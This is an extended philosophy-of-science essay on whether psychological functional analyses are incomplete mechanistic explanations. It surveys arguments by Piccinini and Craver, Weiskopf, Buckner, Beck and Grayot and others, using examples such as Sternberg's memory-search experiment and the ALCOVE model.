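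The third premise follows from Craver's definition of a sketch, but an incomplete thing of some kind is not always a thing of that kind, just as an unfinished bridge may not be a bridge yet. Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, finds it odd to count a model as a mechanistic explanation if it lacks every feature that makes an explanation mechanistic. Piccinini and Craver can reply that a functional analysis has some of these features. They hold that a mechanistic explanation describes both what components do and what they are made of, so a functional analysis already contains part of one.

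The second premise is the most disputed. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, a paper in *Erkenntnis*, summarises the reasoning behind it. If psychologists test their theories only against behaviour, two theories that describe different processes inside a person may make all the same predictions. Psychologists then cannot tell which theory is correct, so neither has enough support to explain anything. Piccinini and Craver therefore require the components of a theory to fit the mechanism. They apply this reasoning separately to three kinds of functional analysis.

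### Tasks, internal states and boxes

A task analysis divides a person's capacity into simpler capacities of the same person. The capacity to follow a recipe, for instance, includes the capacities to read and to recognise the ingredients. Dividing the cook's work into what she does before noon and what she does afterwards would explain nothing. Piccinini and Craver argue that a simpler capacity belongs in an explanation only if "specific components or specific configurations of components" have it, and that otherwise the analysis divides up behaviour arbitrarily. They conclude that a task analysis is either "an elliptical form of mechanistic explanation" or no explanation.

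Weiskopf rejects the assumption that an analysis without components can only redescribe a capacity or suggest how it might work. He argues that psychologists can test such an analysis, and gives the example of a child doing division. A reader of Piccinini's announcement made a similar point using Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on puzzles in which letters stand for digits, such as SEND + MORE = MONEY. Their task analysis predicted with about 90% accuracy how people would tackle the puzzles. The reader thought this would be a striking accident if the analysis had captured nothing about how people solve them, though he granted that it explained only the steps, their order and the result.

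A mechanist could accept all this and add that something in the puzzle-solver must carry out the steps. The philosopher David Barrett, a critic of Piccinini and Craver, agrees that functional analyses imply this. On Cummins's assembly line, somebody or something does each task at some place on the line. But a mechanistic explanation also has to describe those parts and how they interact. Barrett objects that if Piccinini and Craver require only that some part or other do each job, then everyone is a mechanist and nobody opposes their thesis.

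Analysis by internal states explains behaviour by conditions such as beliefs and desires. For example, a woman waves because she wants to greet a friend and believes that the friend will see her. Piccinini and Craver hold that such states must be states of the system's components. In a ticket machine that charges two coins, for instance, the second coin has a different effect from the first, so something inside the machine, perhaps a lever or a memory chip, must be in a different condition after the first coin.

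*The Distinctness Question* accepts that these states need components but denies that the states explain capacities. A person keeps the capacity to recognise faces while their internal states come and go, so those states cannot by themselves explain the capacity. Beliefs and desires explain particular actions, such as waving, but the argument was supposed to be about capacities. The paper also excludes task analyses, because they assign capacities to the whole person while mechanistic explanations assign them to parts.

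That leaves box-and-arrow models, in which each box is a component identified by its function and each arrow is a flow of information. A model of face recognition might have a box that stores the faces a person has seen. A neuroscientist might assign the same function to part of the fusiform face area, a region of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Piccinini and Craver argue that psychologists who have to respect such findings will describe the system better than those who accept any diagram that fits the behaviour. Their argument is most plausible for box-and-arrow models, since the boxes already stand for components. The models Weiskopf defends are also of this kind, so restricting the argument to box-and-arrow models doesn't avoid the disagreement with him.

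### Same kind, combinable, or inferior

Piccinini and Craver draw several conclusions at once. Barberis separates three of them:

- **No Distinctness:** functional analysis and mechanistic explanation do not differ in kind.
- **Integration:** every functional analysis is a mechanistic explanation, though an incomplete one.
- **Subordination:** functional analyses are unsatisfactory explanations because they leave out the mechanism.

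Piccinini and Craver also use "integration" to mean combining the findings of psychology and neuroscience into one description of a mechanism with many levels. This differs from Barberis's Integration, because scientists can combine explanations of different kinds.

A weak form of No Distinctness is easy to accept. Barberis points out that psychologists and neuroscientists both use simplified models to explain. In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf similarly places mechanistic explanations and many psychological ones in a wider class of causal explanations that use components. Neither claim makes psychology a branch of the study of mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich finds the debate a little strange, because philosophers roughly agree that a mechanistic explanation provides information about the mechanism that produces a phenomenon. They disagree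 about whether a functional model provides the right sort of information.

Piccinini and Craver think that combining the two sciences requires giving up the autonomy of psychology, the idea that psychology and neuroscience place no direct constraints on each other. *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation* (De Vivo, 2016) quotes their definition, on which a functional analysis directly constrains a mechanistic explanation if it narrows the range of structures that could have the capacities it describes. For example, if people can hold a telephone number in mind for twenty seconds, no circuit that loses its contents in one second can be their whole store. Neuroscience can also constrain psychology. If neuroscientists find that a circuit loses its contents in one second, psychologists cannot treat it as a twenty-second store.

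Sciences that nobody would merge often constrain each other in this way. Barrett's example is an island that, according to geologists, broke away from the mainland 20,000 years ago. Biologists then have to explain how the island's species have evolved apart from their mainland relatives for that long. The geology constrains the evolutionary explanation without making it a geological one. De Vivo adds that two properties can constrain each other without both having to appear in every explanation. Combining the sciences therefore doesn't require No Distinctness. De Vivo also argues that psychology could give adequate explanations in its own terms even if they were mechanistic in kind, because psychologists and neuroscientists ask different questions about the same system. So No Distinctness doesn't make psychology dependent on neuroscience.

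Subordination is harder to settle. Barberis argues that mechanists cannot accept both Subordination and Integration, because making a model more precise makes it less general, meaning that it fits fewer possible systems. Suppose one psychologist describes a memory store that holds between three and nine items, and another describes one that holds exactly seven. Every store that fits the second description also fits the first, but many stores fit only the first.

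Barberis asks whether mechanists value generality. If they do, they should accept that a psychologist's explanation can be satisfactory even when it leaves out neural detail to cover more systems, so Subordination is false. If they do not, functional analysis has an aim that mechanistic explanation lacks, so Integration is false.

A mechanist could escape the second half of this dilemma by denying that explanations of one kind must share all their aims. The first half is more convincing, partly because Craver has written that abstract descriptions of the hippocampus reveal regularities that more precise ones hide. The first half counts against Piccinini and Craver's statement that "full-blown mechanistic models are to be preferred", if they mean it for every purpose. A full model could still be better for explaining one particular brain.

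Piccinini takes a more generous view of sketches in his later book, *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*. He allows that a sketch can be somewhat explanatory, and holds that identifying the components and their organisation would add "explanatory depth". The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why, in that case, anyone should discourage scientists from purely psychological theorising.

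### Filling in a sketch

Calling a model a sketch implies that adding the missing details would turn it into a description of the mechanism. Weiskopf accepts that this will happen with some cognitive models, whose components will turn out to have locations and whose stages will match a pathway in the brain. He denies that it must happen with all of them, because psychologists can also refine a model by adding more functional abstractions. For example, they have divided the phonological loop into a store for sounds and a process of silent rehearsal. This makes the model more detailed but does not by itself show where either component is.

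The history of psychology offers Weiskopf some support. *The Distinctness Question* discusses work by the philosopher Catherine Stinson, who found cases in research on attention and memory where psychologists did not replace functional terms with neural ones over time. Psychologists who described attention as a filter on incoming information refined the idea, but the filter remained abstract. Neuroscientists who described the sodium channel in a nerve cell as a filter, by contrast, went on to fill in its physical details.

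A mechanist can answer that this history shows only what psychologists chose to investigate, and that the brain must carry out each function somehow, whether or not anyone looks for the parts that do it. Weiskopf agrees that there may be an underlying mechanism, but does not accept that it must have one part for each component of the model.

Both sides therefore make claims about how particular models relate to the brain, and that relation may differ from model to model. Adding detail to JIM's fast enabling links would clearly not turn them into a part of the mechanism. Nobody yet knows whether the same is true of attention gates. This evidence does not establish that every explanatory functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, though many may well be.

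### Evidence from behaviour

Barrett takes Piccinini and Craver to mean that nobody has adequate reason to accept a functional analysis without evidence from neuroscience. He replies that behaviour can provide adequate reason, and draws on an example from Cummins about two ways to multiply. To find 23 × 47, one machine adds up 47 copies of 23. The other multiplies 23 by 7 and by 40, then adds the results. Both get 1,081, but the first machine takes about twice as long to find 23 × 98, while the second takes roughly the same time for both problems. An observer can therefore tell the machines apart by timing them, without looking inside.

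Someone could build a machine that uses the second method, calculates how long the first would have taken, and delays its answer to match. Barrett admits that it might then be very difficult to identify the method from behaviour. He suggests that an experimenter might find a task that disrupts the timing component, and that scientists can prefer the simpler hypothesis if no such task is found.

Shapiro (2017), in *Mechanism or Bust?*, relies on a real experiment. In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits. After a short delay they saw a test digit, and pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it had not. They made few errors, so the informative measure was how long they took. Average response time rose in a straight line with the number of digits on the list, n:

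response time ≈ 397 + 38n milliseconds

The 397 milliseconds cover whatever does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the lever. The slope of 38 milliseconds per digit suggests that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time.

If people stopped as soon as they found a match, they would need an average of (n + 1)/2 comparisons to answer "yes" for a list of n digits, because a match is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. They would need all n to answer "no". For six digits, that is 3.5 comparisons against 6. Response times for "yes" would therefore rise by only 19 milliseconds per digit if those for "no" rose by 38. Sternberg found that the two slopes were about the same. He concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that people check the whole list even after finding a match. They are not aware of doing so.

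Shapiro argues that exhaustive search explains the response times and that nothing is missing from the explanation. Rumana (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* that the question is why a person takes as long to say "yes" as to say "no", instead of answering "yes" sooner. The person checks every digit in both cases, and naming the nerve cells that do the checking would not improve this explanation.

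The experiment also illustrates Piccinini and Craver's worry about rival theories. Suppose people compare the test digit with every remembered digit at once, but have a fixed processing capacity to divide among the comparisons. If one comparison takes 38 milliseconds with the full capacity, six simultaneous comparisons with a sixth of the capacity each take 228 milliseconds and finish together. Response times would then rise by 38 milliseconds per digit for both answers, as they do in an exhaustive search of one digit after another. These response times therefore cannot show which of the two processes people use.

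Further behavioural experiments or recordings from the brain might help psychologists find out which functional analysis is true. Weiskopf also accepts that neural evidence can help in this way. But if people do search one digit at a time, the search explains their response times whether researchers discovered it through behavioural experiments or brain recordings.

### What psychologists do and what they should do

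*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* also raises an objection to both sides. The thesis that functional analyses are mechanism sketches is about what psychologists do. Piccinini and Craver support it by arguing that psychologists would fail to explain anything if they did anything else. Even if that is right, it shows only that psychologists should describe mechanisms. Barrett and Shapiro's argument that functional analyses can explain without neural detail doesn't establish what psychologists do either.

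The objection depends on an account of what makes something a mechanism sketch. Many psychological models contain no neural terms at all, so a sketch need not contain them. The paper proposes that a model is a mechanism sketch if the people who use it intend words such as "store" to refer to neural structures, including structures they cannot yet identify. A functional analysis is a model whose users intend to refer to functional states and not to neural structures. Nobody can coherently have both intentions, so on these definitions no functional analysis is a sketch. The paper therefore restates Piccinini and Craver's thesis as the claim that there are no functional analyses, only mechanism sketches.

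Evidence for the restated thesis would have to come from psychologists' work, such as a gradual replacement of functional terms with neural ones. Stinson's cases are evidence against the thesis, but they do not refute it, because psychologists might intend to refer to neural structures without naming them. The paper also suggests that as cognitive neuroscience expands and attracts more funding, psychologists may come to find it artificial not to think of their own models as sketches.

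A mechanist could avoid much of this by defining a sketch by its content instead of its users' intentions. A list of what happens at each stage in a factory leaves out the machines, whatever its author intended. Piccinini and Craver could then limit their thesis to the functional analyses that explain something, and their argument about what an explanation needs would become relevant. The paper considers this narrower thesis and objects that it concerns only explanatory psychology, when the original question was about psychology as people practise it. This is a fair criticism of the 2011 argument, which covers psychological explanation in general. But Weiskopf, Barrett and Shapiro deny the narrower thesis, so their disagreement with Piccinini and Craver remains.

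### Full explanations of single responses

Rumana tries to find a version of the argument that survives these objections. Its main premise is that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations represent the same kind of dependencies, meaning the things on which a person's behaviour depends. A further premise has to connect this with the conclusion that they are the same kind of explanation. Rumana distinguishes two candidates:

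- **Weak:** if two explanations represent the same kind of dependencies, they are explanations of the same kind.
- **Strong:** two explanations are of the same kind if, and only if, they represent the same kind of dependencies.

Rumana attributes the strong premise to Piccinini and Craver. That premise rules out other ways of classifying explanations, such as by the mathematics they use, or at least makes them less important. The weak premise allows these classifications and is enough for the argument. Rumana uses it so that people who disagree about the nature of explanation can still accept the reasoning.

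Critics object to the main premise on the grounds that a functional analysis represents only events, such as the comparison of two digits, while a mechanistic explanation also represents the objects involved. Piccinini and Craver reply that events and objects depend on each other; for example, there is no firing without a nerve cell that fires. But people can still describe one without the other, and Rumana accepts that there are often good reasons to do so.

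One reason is multiple realisation. If different people's brains carry out the same steps with different structures, an explanation of how people in general recognise a digit should describe the steps and omit the structures. Another reason is that many explanations answer a question about a contrast. To explain why Socrates died rather than lived, it is enough to say that his drink contained poison. Shapiro's use of Sternberg's experiment is such a case, since it explains why answering "yes" takes as long as answering "no" rather than less time.

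Rumana therefore restricts the argument to full explanations of single pieces of behaviour. A full explanation of Socrates's death would include everything that made a difference to any aspect of it. Likewise, a full explanation of one person's pull on a lever would include both the comparison of digits and the nerve cells that carried it out, since there would be no reason to include the events and leave out the objects.

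This makes the argument easier to defend, but it no longer applies to most of what it was meant to cover. Piccinini and Craver set out to discuss explanations of capacities, which people keep from one occasion to the next and share with others. Sternberg wanted to know how people search their memories, not everything that contributed to one movement of one lever. Rumana concedes that scientists with limited resources could not meet the standard of a full explanation, but thinks the standard is still suitable for classifying explanations.

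Even the restricted argument may fail, according to Rumana, because functional analyses also represent the task that a person is performing. In Sternberg's experiment, each step in the participant corresponds to something in the task:

| In the task | In the participant |
|---|---|
| Marks form digits | Encodes the marks |
| Digits stand for numbers | Represents the numbers |
| The test number is or is not on the list | Identifies whether it is on the list |
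| One lever expresses the true answer | Reaches a verdict |
| Pulling that lever is correct | Pulls a lever |

Rumana argues that psychologists use this correspondence to explain why people answer correctly far more often than they would by chance. Each step in the participant must "register" its partner in the task, not just be paired with it, because any five steps can be paired with any other five. In *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, Rumana accounts for the fit between mechanisms and tasks in terms of constraints that the task places on the whole mechanism. A component registers part of the task by satisfying one of these constraints. The correspondence does not determine every detail of the search. People could answer correctly by checking the whole list or by stopping at a match, so Sternberg needed response times to decide between the two.

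The items in the left-hand column are facts about symbols, numbers and instructions, not parts or activities of a brain. If such facts hold independently of the mechanism that performs the task, functional analysis represents something that mechanistic explanation does not, so the two are distinct. But many philosophers would rather define a task as what a mechanism does, or what natural selection shaped it to do. On either definition, the task adds nothing new, and the restricted argument succeeds. Rumana favours the view that tasks are independent of mechanisms, but defends only the conditional conclusion.

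Mistakes are a problem for the simplest way of making tasks depend on mechanisms. If the task were whatever the participant's mechanism does, nobody could pull the wrong lever. A definition based on natural selection avoids this, because a mechanism can fail to do what evolution shaped it to do, but the definition's supporters would have to explain how evolution determines which lever means "yes". A mechanist could also grant that the correct answer depends only on the list and the instructions, and treat correctness as part of what psychologists want to explain instead of part of the explanation. Sternberg's slopes fit that reply fairly well, because exhaustive search explains why "yes" takes as long as "no" without reference to which answers are correct.

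## The argument that a localised model always answers more questions

Cameron Buckner argued in 2015 that a functional model whose components match no parts of the mechanism correctly answers fewer what-if questions than a localised model, which assigns each component to an identifiable part. Weiskopf, who defends functional models, also treats the ability to answer such questions as a mark of a good explanation. Sternberg's response times support a functional explanation without any evidence about nerve cells, but Buckner's objection would stand even if the evidence for functional explanations were excellent.

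Buckner calls counterfactual power the "common currency" for deciding between functional and mechanistic interpretations of a model (quoted in Beck and Grayot 2021, *New functionalism and the social and behavioral sciences*). Other things being equal, he prefers the interpretation that supports true answers to more what-if questions. Weiskopf had distinguished answering such questions from controlling a system. Buckner replies that questions about the results of interfering with a system are still what-if questions, so a model that gives wrong answers to them does worse on Weiskopf's measure too.

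### Components that match no part

Buckner argues that a fiction may help a model account for one aspect of a capacity, but makes the model worse at predicting and explaining whatever the modeller has invented. JIM's fast enabling links have this fault, but Buckner prefers to discuss backpropagation, because Weiskopf's functional kinds have to appear in many models and only versions of JIM use the links.

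Psychologists have used backpropagation, the procedure by which ALCOVE adjusts attention, to model many kinds of learning. If brains send no error signals backwards, a network that uses them might still end up sorting pictures as people do. But it would imply that people stop learning when those signals are blocked, although brains would have no such signals to block. The match in final performance would also be weak evidence about how people learn, because networks trained by backpropagation can learn a very wide range of tasks. Some researchers think that brains may do something similar to backpropagation, in which case it would not be a fiction.

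False answers of this sort show where a model needs work. They do not show that a better model exists unless someone can build one that explains as much without the invention. Buckner's comparison assumes that the two models are otherwise equal.

Buckner distinguishes "fissional" reifications, which split one mechanism into two components, from "fusional" ones, which merge several mechanisms into a single component. He uses what he calls the "A without B" challenge against fissional reifications. If a system cannot do A without engaging the mechanism that does B, a model that treats A and B as distinct capacities will have less counterfactual power than an otherwise identical model that treats them as two aspects of one capacity.

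Suppose a psychologist's model contains one store of faces for recognising people and another for picturing them from memory, but people in fact use a single store for both. They score 90% on tests of each capacity, and someone who has lost the store can only guess, which gives 50%. An injury then destroys a person's ability to recognise faces:

| | Recognising faces | Picturing faces |
|---|---|---|
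| Everyone before the injury | 90% | 90% |
| Two-store model without its recognition store | 50% | 90% |
| One-store model without its store | 50% | 50% |
| The injured person | 50% | 50% |

The models fit equally well before the injury, so testing healthy people's accuracy could not decide between them. A supporter of the two-store model could say that the injury happened to destroy both stores. That would fit this case, but the model would still imply that some other injury could remove recognition alone, which no injury to a single shared store could do.

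Taken literally, the test rejects some good models. Reading aloud uses the mechanism for speaking, yet people who lose the ability to read can sometimes still speak. A model that treated reading aloud and speaking as two aspects of one capacity would wrongly predict that these people lose both. The test gives the right result when a single mechanism is fully responsible for both abilities, so that nothing could disable one without disabling the other.

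Weiskopf's standard example of a reification, the symbol, may fail even this stricter test. In computer-like theories of thought, a process can read a symbol, and a theorist can imagine deleting the symbol without changing the process. But if the same neural activity in a brain both carries the information and acts on it, deleting the symbol would also change the process.

Merging components in a model hides their separate failures. Suppose a description of a bicycle treats the front and rear brakes as a single component, "the brakes", which either works or fails. When the rear cable snaps, neither option is right, because the rider can still stop but takes longer. Just and Carpenter's single quantity of activation could hide separate failures in the same way.

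Some people with amnesia can learn a new skill without remembering the lessons, which suggests that memory for skills (procedural memory) and memory for facts and events (declarative memory) depend on different mechanisms. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* uses this case to explore the limits of inferring two kinds from two separable mechanisms. Buckner's measure suggests one limit, since researchers lose nothing by keeping a merged component if the mechanisms never fail separately in a way that affects the capacity they want to explain. Buckner accepts this, and says that a merger that loses no counterfactual power is a form of abstraction.

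### Abstractions and the dilemma

A functional abstraction describes something the system really does, so it need not give false answers. Buckner objects that it leaves some questions unanswered. He considers two reasons a functionalist might still refuse to treat the abstraction as a sketch.

One possibility is that nobody could locate the component even in principle. Buckner sees little reason to believe this of the components in cognitive models once modellers have removed fictions and reifications. The best candidates for components that can't be located come from models of the brain as a system in which control is distributed and most interactions form loops. But those models are also hard to divide into functional components, so they do not support the models Weiskopf defends.

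The other, practical reason is that a mechanism may be too complicated to be worth describing. Buckner grants that an abstraction is useful in such a case, but he treats it as a mechanism sketch, which someone could elaborate into a fuller model. He requires only that the components could in principle have locations, not that anyone has found them.

The result is a dilemma. A functional component either reduces a model's counterfactual power, as fictions and reifications do, or belongs to a sketch that researchers should ideally fill in. Either way, it does not explain independently of mechanisms. Beck and Grayot point out that the dilemma applies to each component separately, so one model can have both problems. JIM has both because its layers are abstractions and its links are fictions.

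### Comparing sets of questions

Buckner's argument about abstractions depends on the claim that filling in a sketch adds answers without removing any. ALCOVE's attention gates are a good test of this claim because people would make the same choices whether attention rescaled items before the comparison or weighted differences during it. In the earlier example, with most attention on shape, people would put the white square in the black square's category about 96% of the time either way.

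Suppose researchers find that people rescale in advance, and that one part of the brain rescales new items while another rescales memories. They can then ask what would happen if the part that rescales memories stopped working. The new item would still shrink to (0.9, 0), but the black square would stay at (1, 1) and the white circle at (0, 0). With the same constants as before, the chance of choosing the black square's category would fall to about 43%. Nobody could work this out from ALCOVE alone, because the answer depends on the brain having several attention strengths for shape that can differ, and ALCOVE has only one.

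Let Q(F) be the set of what-if questions that a functional model F answers correctly, and let Q(M) be the corresponding set for M, a localised elaboration of F. Buckner's argument requires Q(M) to contain every question in Q(F) and at least one other.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a relation between two models, called counterfactual abstraction, that guarantees the first half of this. Each variable in the higher-level model corresponds to its own group of variables in the lower-level model, with no overlap between groups, and a rule translates the values. The relation holds if both models give the same answer to every what-if question that the higher-level model can answer. In the ALCOVE example, the single attention strength corresponds to the whole group of rescaling factors. Setting attention to 0.7 in F means setting every factor to 0.7 in M, and both models predict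 the same choices.

When this relation holds, M is correct about everything that F is correct about. M can be used to answer further questions if its parts can change in ways that F cannot describe, as when one rescaling factor fails and the others do not. The relation cannot hold for a model with a fissional reification, because two of the model's variables would have to correspond to the same part.

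The added detail must also be true. If the brain weights differences during the comparison, the prediction of 43% is wrong, and M has no advantage over F on that question. A worse mistake in the detail could make M wrong on questions that F answers correctly. Researchers who replace a functional model with a description of cells, instead of adding the cells to it, may no longer be able to ask the questions that model addressed. Someone who had a complete wiring diagram but didn't know which activity amounts to attending to shape could not say what would happen if a person attended to colour instead.

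Questions also differ in importance. Suppose each one has a weight of zero or more, and a model's score is the total weight of the questions it answers correctly. If Q(M) contains Q(F), the localised model M can never score less than F, whatever the weights are, and the two tie if the extra questions all have zero weight. M can then be worse than F only if its extra detail has some drawback of its own, such as making the model harder to use. If each model answers some questions that the other does not, either can score higher, depending on the weights.

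### Many kinds of system

That happens when a model has to cover many systems. Weiskopf's example of lateral inhibition involves horseshoe crabs, mammals and silicon retinas, which sharpen contrast in the same way with different parts. Suppose a general model of lateral inhibition answers ten questions about contrast in each system. A localised model of one system answers the same ten questions for that system, plus five about its parts, such as what happens to a crab's vision if something blocks histamine:

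| Model | Questions about contrast | Questions about parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General functional model | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Localised model of the crab | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| All three localised models together | 30 | 15 | 45 |

For the crab alone, the localised model answers every question that the general model does. Across all three systems, the general model answers twice as many questions as that localised model. The three localised models together answer even more, but they don't help with a fourth, unexamined system. The general model answers ten more questions about that system, provided that it also uses lateral inhibition.

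A general model supports those answers only if its implications hold for physically different systems. In *Social Kinds*, Guala argues that categories in the social sciences can meet this requirement. He describes how multiply realised kinds can support inferences between societies with no shared history, using examples from monetary economics and anthropology.

A 2022 reply to Buckner builds on this point and argues that he overlooks counterfactuals that multiple realisation itself supplies, such as what would happen if a different mechanism carried out the same function. An example is the experiment in which researchers replaced a lobster's nerve cell with an electronic one. A description of the roles of the circuit's members implies that the rhythm can continue if the replacement plays the same role, whereas a description of only living cells and their chemistry does not. But a mechanist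 who describes both the cells and their roles can also predict the result, so the experiment does not favour a purely functional model of that circuit.

The reply draws on *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* (Ross 2020), which argues that the answer changes when researchers want to explain a type of event instead of a single case. In Elliott Sober's example, one smoker gets lung cancer because of a particular carcinogen in the smoke, and the carcinogen explains that case at least as well as smoking does. Ross accepts that the carcinogen caused the cancer in that case. But cigarettes contain different carcinogens, and any one of them accounts for only some of the disease in a population.

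In a simplified example, smoking causes all 1,000 cases of lung cancer in a population, and each of five carcinogens in the smoke causes 200 of them. Removing one carcinogen would prevent 200 cases, whereas getting everyone to stop smoking would prevent all 1,000. In Ross's terms, smoking has control of broader scope. Someone who knew about only one of the carcinogens might wrongly expect its removal to end the disease.

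A reductionist could list all the carcinogens, joined by "or". Ross sees several problems with such lists. Between 75 and 300 gene mutations can each cause retinitis pigmentosa, a disease of the retina, and scientists rarely explain a disease by listing so many causes. It is also unclear what it would mean to change an "or" statement, since an experimenter can only change one or more of the items in it. And a list does not explain why such different causes have the same effect. This last problem seems the most serious, because explaining the shared effect would also help researchers predict which unlisted mutations would cause the disease.

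Ross's answer for retinitis pigmentosa supports Buckner as much as Weiskopf. The mutations have the same effect because they all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina. Biologists call such a point of convergence a final common pathway. This pathway covers nearly all the cases and has a definite location. Ross concludes that the best explanation may lie at a low, middle or high level, depending on where the unifying cause is, and rejects the strong claim that higher-level sciences are autonomous.

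The 2022 reply is right that a localised model of one system need not answer every question that a general functional model answers. But as the example of bicycle brakes showed, this doesn't mean that the general model must have components without locations. The reply also depends on psychological capacities being multiply realised. Weiskopf names Shapiro, Bechtel and Mundale, and Polger among those who have attacked that view.

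### Explanatory purpose

Beck and Grayot accept that fictions and reifications can reduce a model's counterfactual power and that abstractions can help researchers find mechanisms. They deny that either fact makes a functional component illegitimate. They think a model should answer as many questions relevant to its purpose as possible, but need not maximise the number of what-if questions it answers.

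Their main example is preference, as economists use the term. Economists assign preferences to people, households and firms, and biologists have used similar models for mice and hermit crabs. Two firms can have the same demand for copper at every price even though they make decisions in different ways. Economists can use preferences to work out what happens when such different agents interact.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Beck and Grayot argue that the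 players' preferences explain this result, and that facts about the players' brains would add nothing to the explanation.

Beck and Grayot distinguish explaining a preference from using it to explain something else. A neuroscientist who wants to know why a person prefers coffee to tea would have to look at the mechanism. An economist usually takes the preference for granted and uses it to explain, for example, the behaviour of a market. Beck and Grayot argue that calling the preference a mechanism sketch misunderstands the economist's purpose, because filling in the sketch would not improve the explanation and could make different agents harder to compare.

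They apply the same reasoning to reifications. A person might choose coffee in the morning for the caffeine and in the afternoon for the taste, so that one stable preference in a model stands for two mechanisms. A café owner deciding how much coffee to order can ignore the difference, but an owner considering serving only decaffeinated coffee needs to account for it, because the morning preference might disappear while the afternoon one remained. The example supports both sides, since the simpler model is good enough for the first owner, but Buckner can say that the more detailed one would serve both owners.

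Beck and Grayot admit that some preferences in economics are fictions. Economists often assume that preferences are continuous, which implies that someone who likes apples prefers 33.33333333% of an apple to 33.33333332% of it. Nobody has preferences that precise, but the assumption makes results easier to derive. Beck and Grayot say economists have to judge case by case whether the convenience is worth the false answers.

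Their defence is weaker when beliefs and preferences are a fissional reification. If one mechanism produces both, economists may be wrong to imagine changing a player's beliefs without changing the preferences. Beck and Grayot reply that it is far from obvious that the models are meant to show what would happen if beliefs changed. But their own explanation of the prisoner's dilemma relies on what a player would do under each of two beliefs. Suppose a player who learns that the other will cooperate becomes fond of them, and so values mutual cooperation at more than 5 points. That player would cooperate, and the explanation would fail at its intended task.

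Their other example comes from the philosopher David Lewis's account of how signals get their meaning. A sexton in a church tower can see whether British troops are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. He tells Paul Revere by hanging no lanterns, one lantern or two, and Revere gives the matching warning. If the sexton and Revere both swapped the meanings of one and two lanterns, the warnings would be just as accurate. Lewis concluded that a signal's meaning depends on its role in the whole arrangement. On this account, the alarm calls of Campbell's monkeys get their meanings in the same way.

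Beck and Grayot argue that breaking the lantern signal down into its parts would obscure its meaning, because no fact about lamps or eyes determines what two lanterns mean. One could object that Lewis's account is about what meaning consists in, not what causes anything. They reply that the number of lights causes Revere's warning, and that it makes no difference whether the lights come from torches or kerosene lamps.

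The example shows that an isolated part cannot explain the meaning of a signal. But mechanists also describe how parts are organised. A description of the sexton's rule, the lanterns, Revere's rule and how they are connected would contain everything that Lewis's account uses, and every component in it would have a location. Buckner can therefore accept that meaning depends on roles without accepting components that correspond to no part.

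Beck and Grayot draw their cases from the social and behavioural sciences, and say that further investigation is needed to tell whether the same defence works for cognitive science. In that field, the defence is easiest to apply when psychologists want to compare different systems, and harder to apply to a model like JIM, which is meant to explain how humans in particular recognise objects.

### Parochialism

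Buckner anticipated an appeal to purpose and called it parochialism. A functionalist can always say that a question the model gets wrong, or cannot answer, lay outside the modeller's aims, and then no failure would count against the model. Buckner thinks this would endanger scientific disagreement. For example, supporters of ALCOVE and SUSTAIN disagree about whether people store only individual examples. If each group could dismiss the evidence for the other model as irrelevant to its own aims, they would never have to resolve that disagreement.

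He also doubts that the excuse fits the modellers whom Weiskopf discusses. Hummel and Biederman wanted to know how visual attention might prevent cells from synchronising by accident, which the fast enabling links do not explain. They also left open whether anatomists would find anything in the brain corresponding to the links. They do not seem to have regarded these questions as outside their aims.

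Beck and Grayot respond that modellers often state their aims beforehand, so a model's limits need not be an excuse invented after it fails. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that his 1971 model was not a first approximation that others could elaborate into a more faithful simulation. Similarly, game-theoretic models of how cooperation evolved are meant to show what natural selection can contribute in general, and biologists do not expect them to describe any one species accurately.

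This answers part of Buckner's charge. Readers can check whether a modeller declared a limit before the results came in, and can expect the model to answer every question within that limit. But a modeller could still declare an aim so narrow that the model is bound to succeed. Beck and Grayot think mechanists have to show that the purposes scientists commonly pursue are illegitimate, though they don't expect this to persuade many mechanists.

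They therefore add a test based on the philosopher Eric Hochstein's view that scientists should assess collections of models instead of single ones. A purpose is more than parochial if achieving it helps other researchers achieve theirs. For example, George Akerlof's model of the used-car market shows what can happen when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of the goods. The same pattern can occur among car buyers in Zurich and buyers of second-hand goods in the Ecuadorian rainforest. An economist who knows the pattern can search more easily for the mechanism behind it in one of those markets.

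On this test, a functional model can gain legitimacy by helping people find mechanisms, which is much of what Buckner wanted from a sketch. Beck and Grayot nevertheless maintain that some purposes require functional components, but they leave open whether every complete collection of models must include mechanistic ones. If it must, a mechanist could accept that a functional model serves its own purpose and still consider the wider explanation incomplete without a localised model.

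## Whether more detail makes a better explanation

Mechanists who call functional models incomplete have to say what would complete them. A full description of a brain would include every atom, and hardly any mechanist wants that much detail in an explanation. Many now hold that only relevant detail improves an explanation. On that view, whether functional models are incomplete depends on whether a component's location is relevant.

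### Detail, location and error

Researchers can improve a model by adding detail, by localising its components or by correcting its mistakes, and they can do any of these without the others. In a simple model of a central heating system, a sensor measures the temperature of the house, a controller compares it with the chosen setting, and the boiler comes on when the house is too cold.

Suppose someone discovers that the controller switches the boiler on at one degree below the setting and off at one degree above it. This detail explains why the boiler doesn't switch on and off every few seconds, but it doesn't show where the controller is. Now suppose a plumber finds the sensor in a box on the hall wall. The steps in the model stay the same, but the owner can now predict that a hot lamp under the box will leave the house cold. Finally, suppose the model includes a timer that the house doesn't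 have. Deleting the timer corrects the model and leaves it less detailed.

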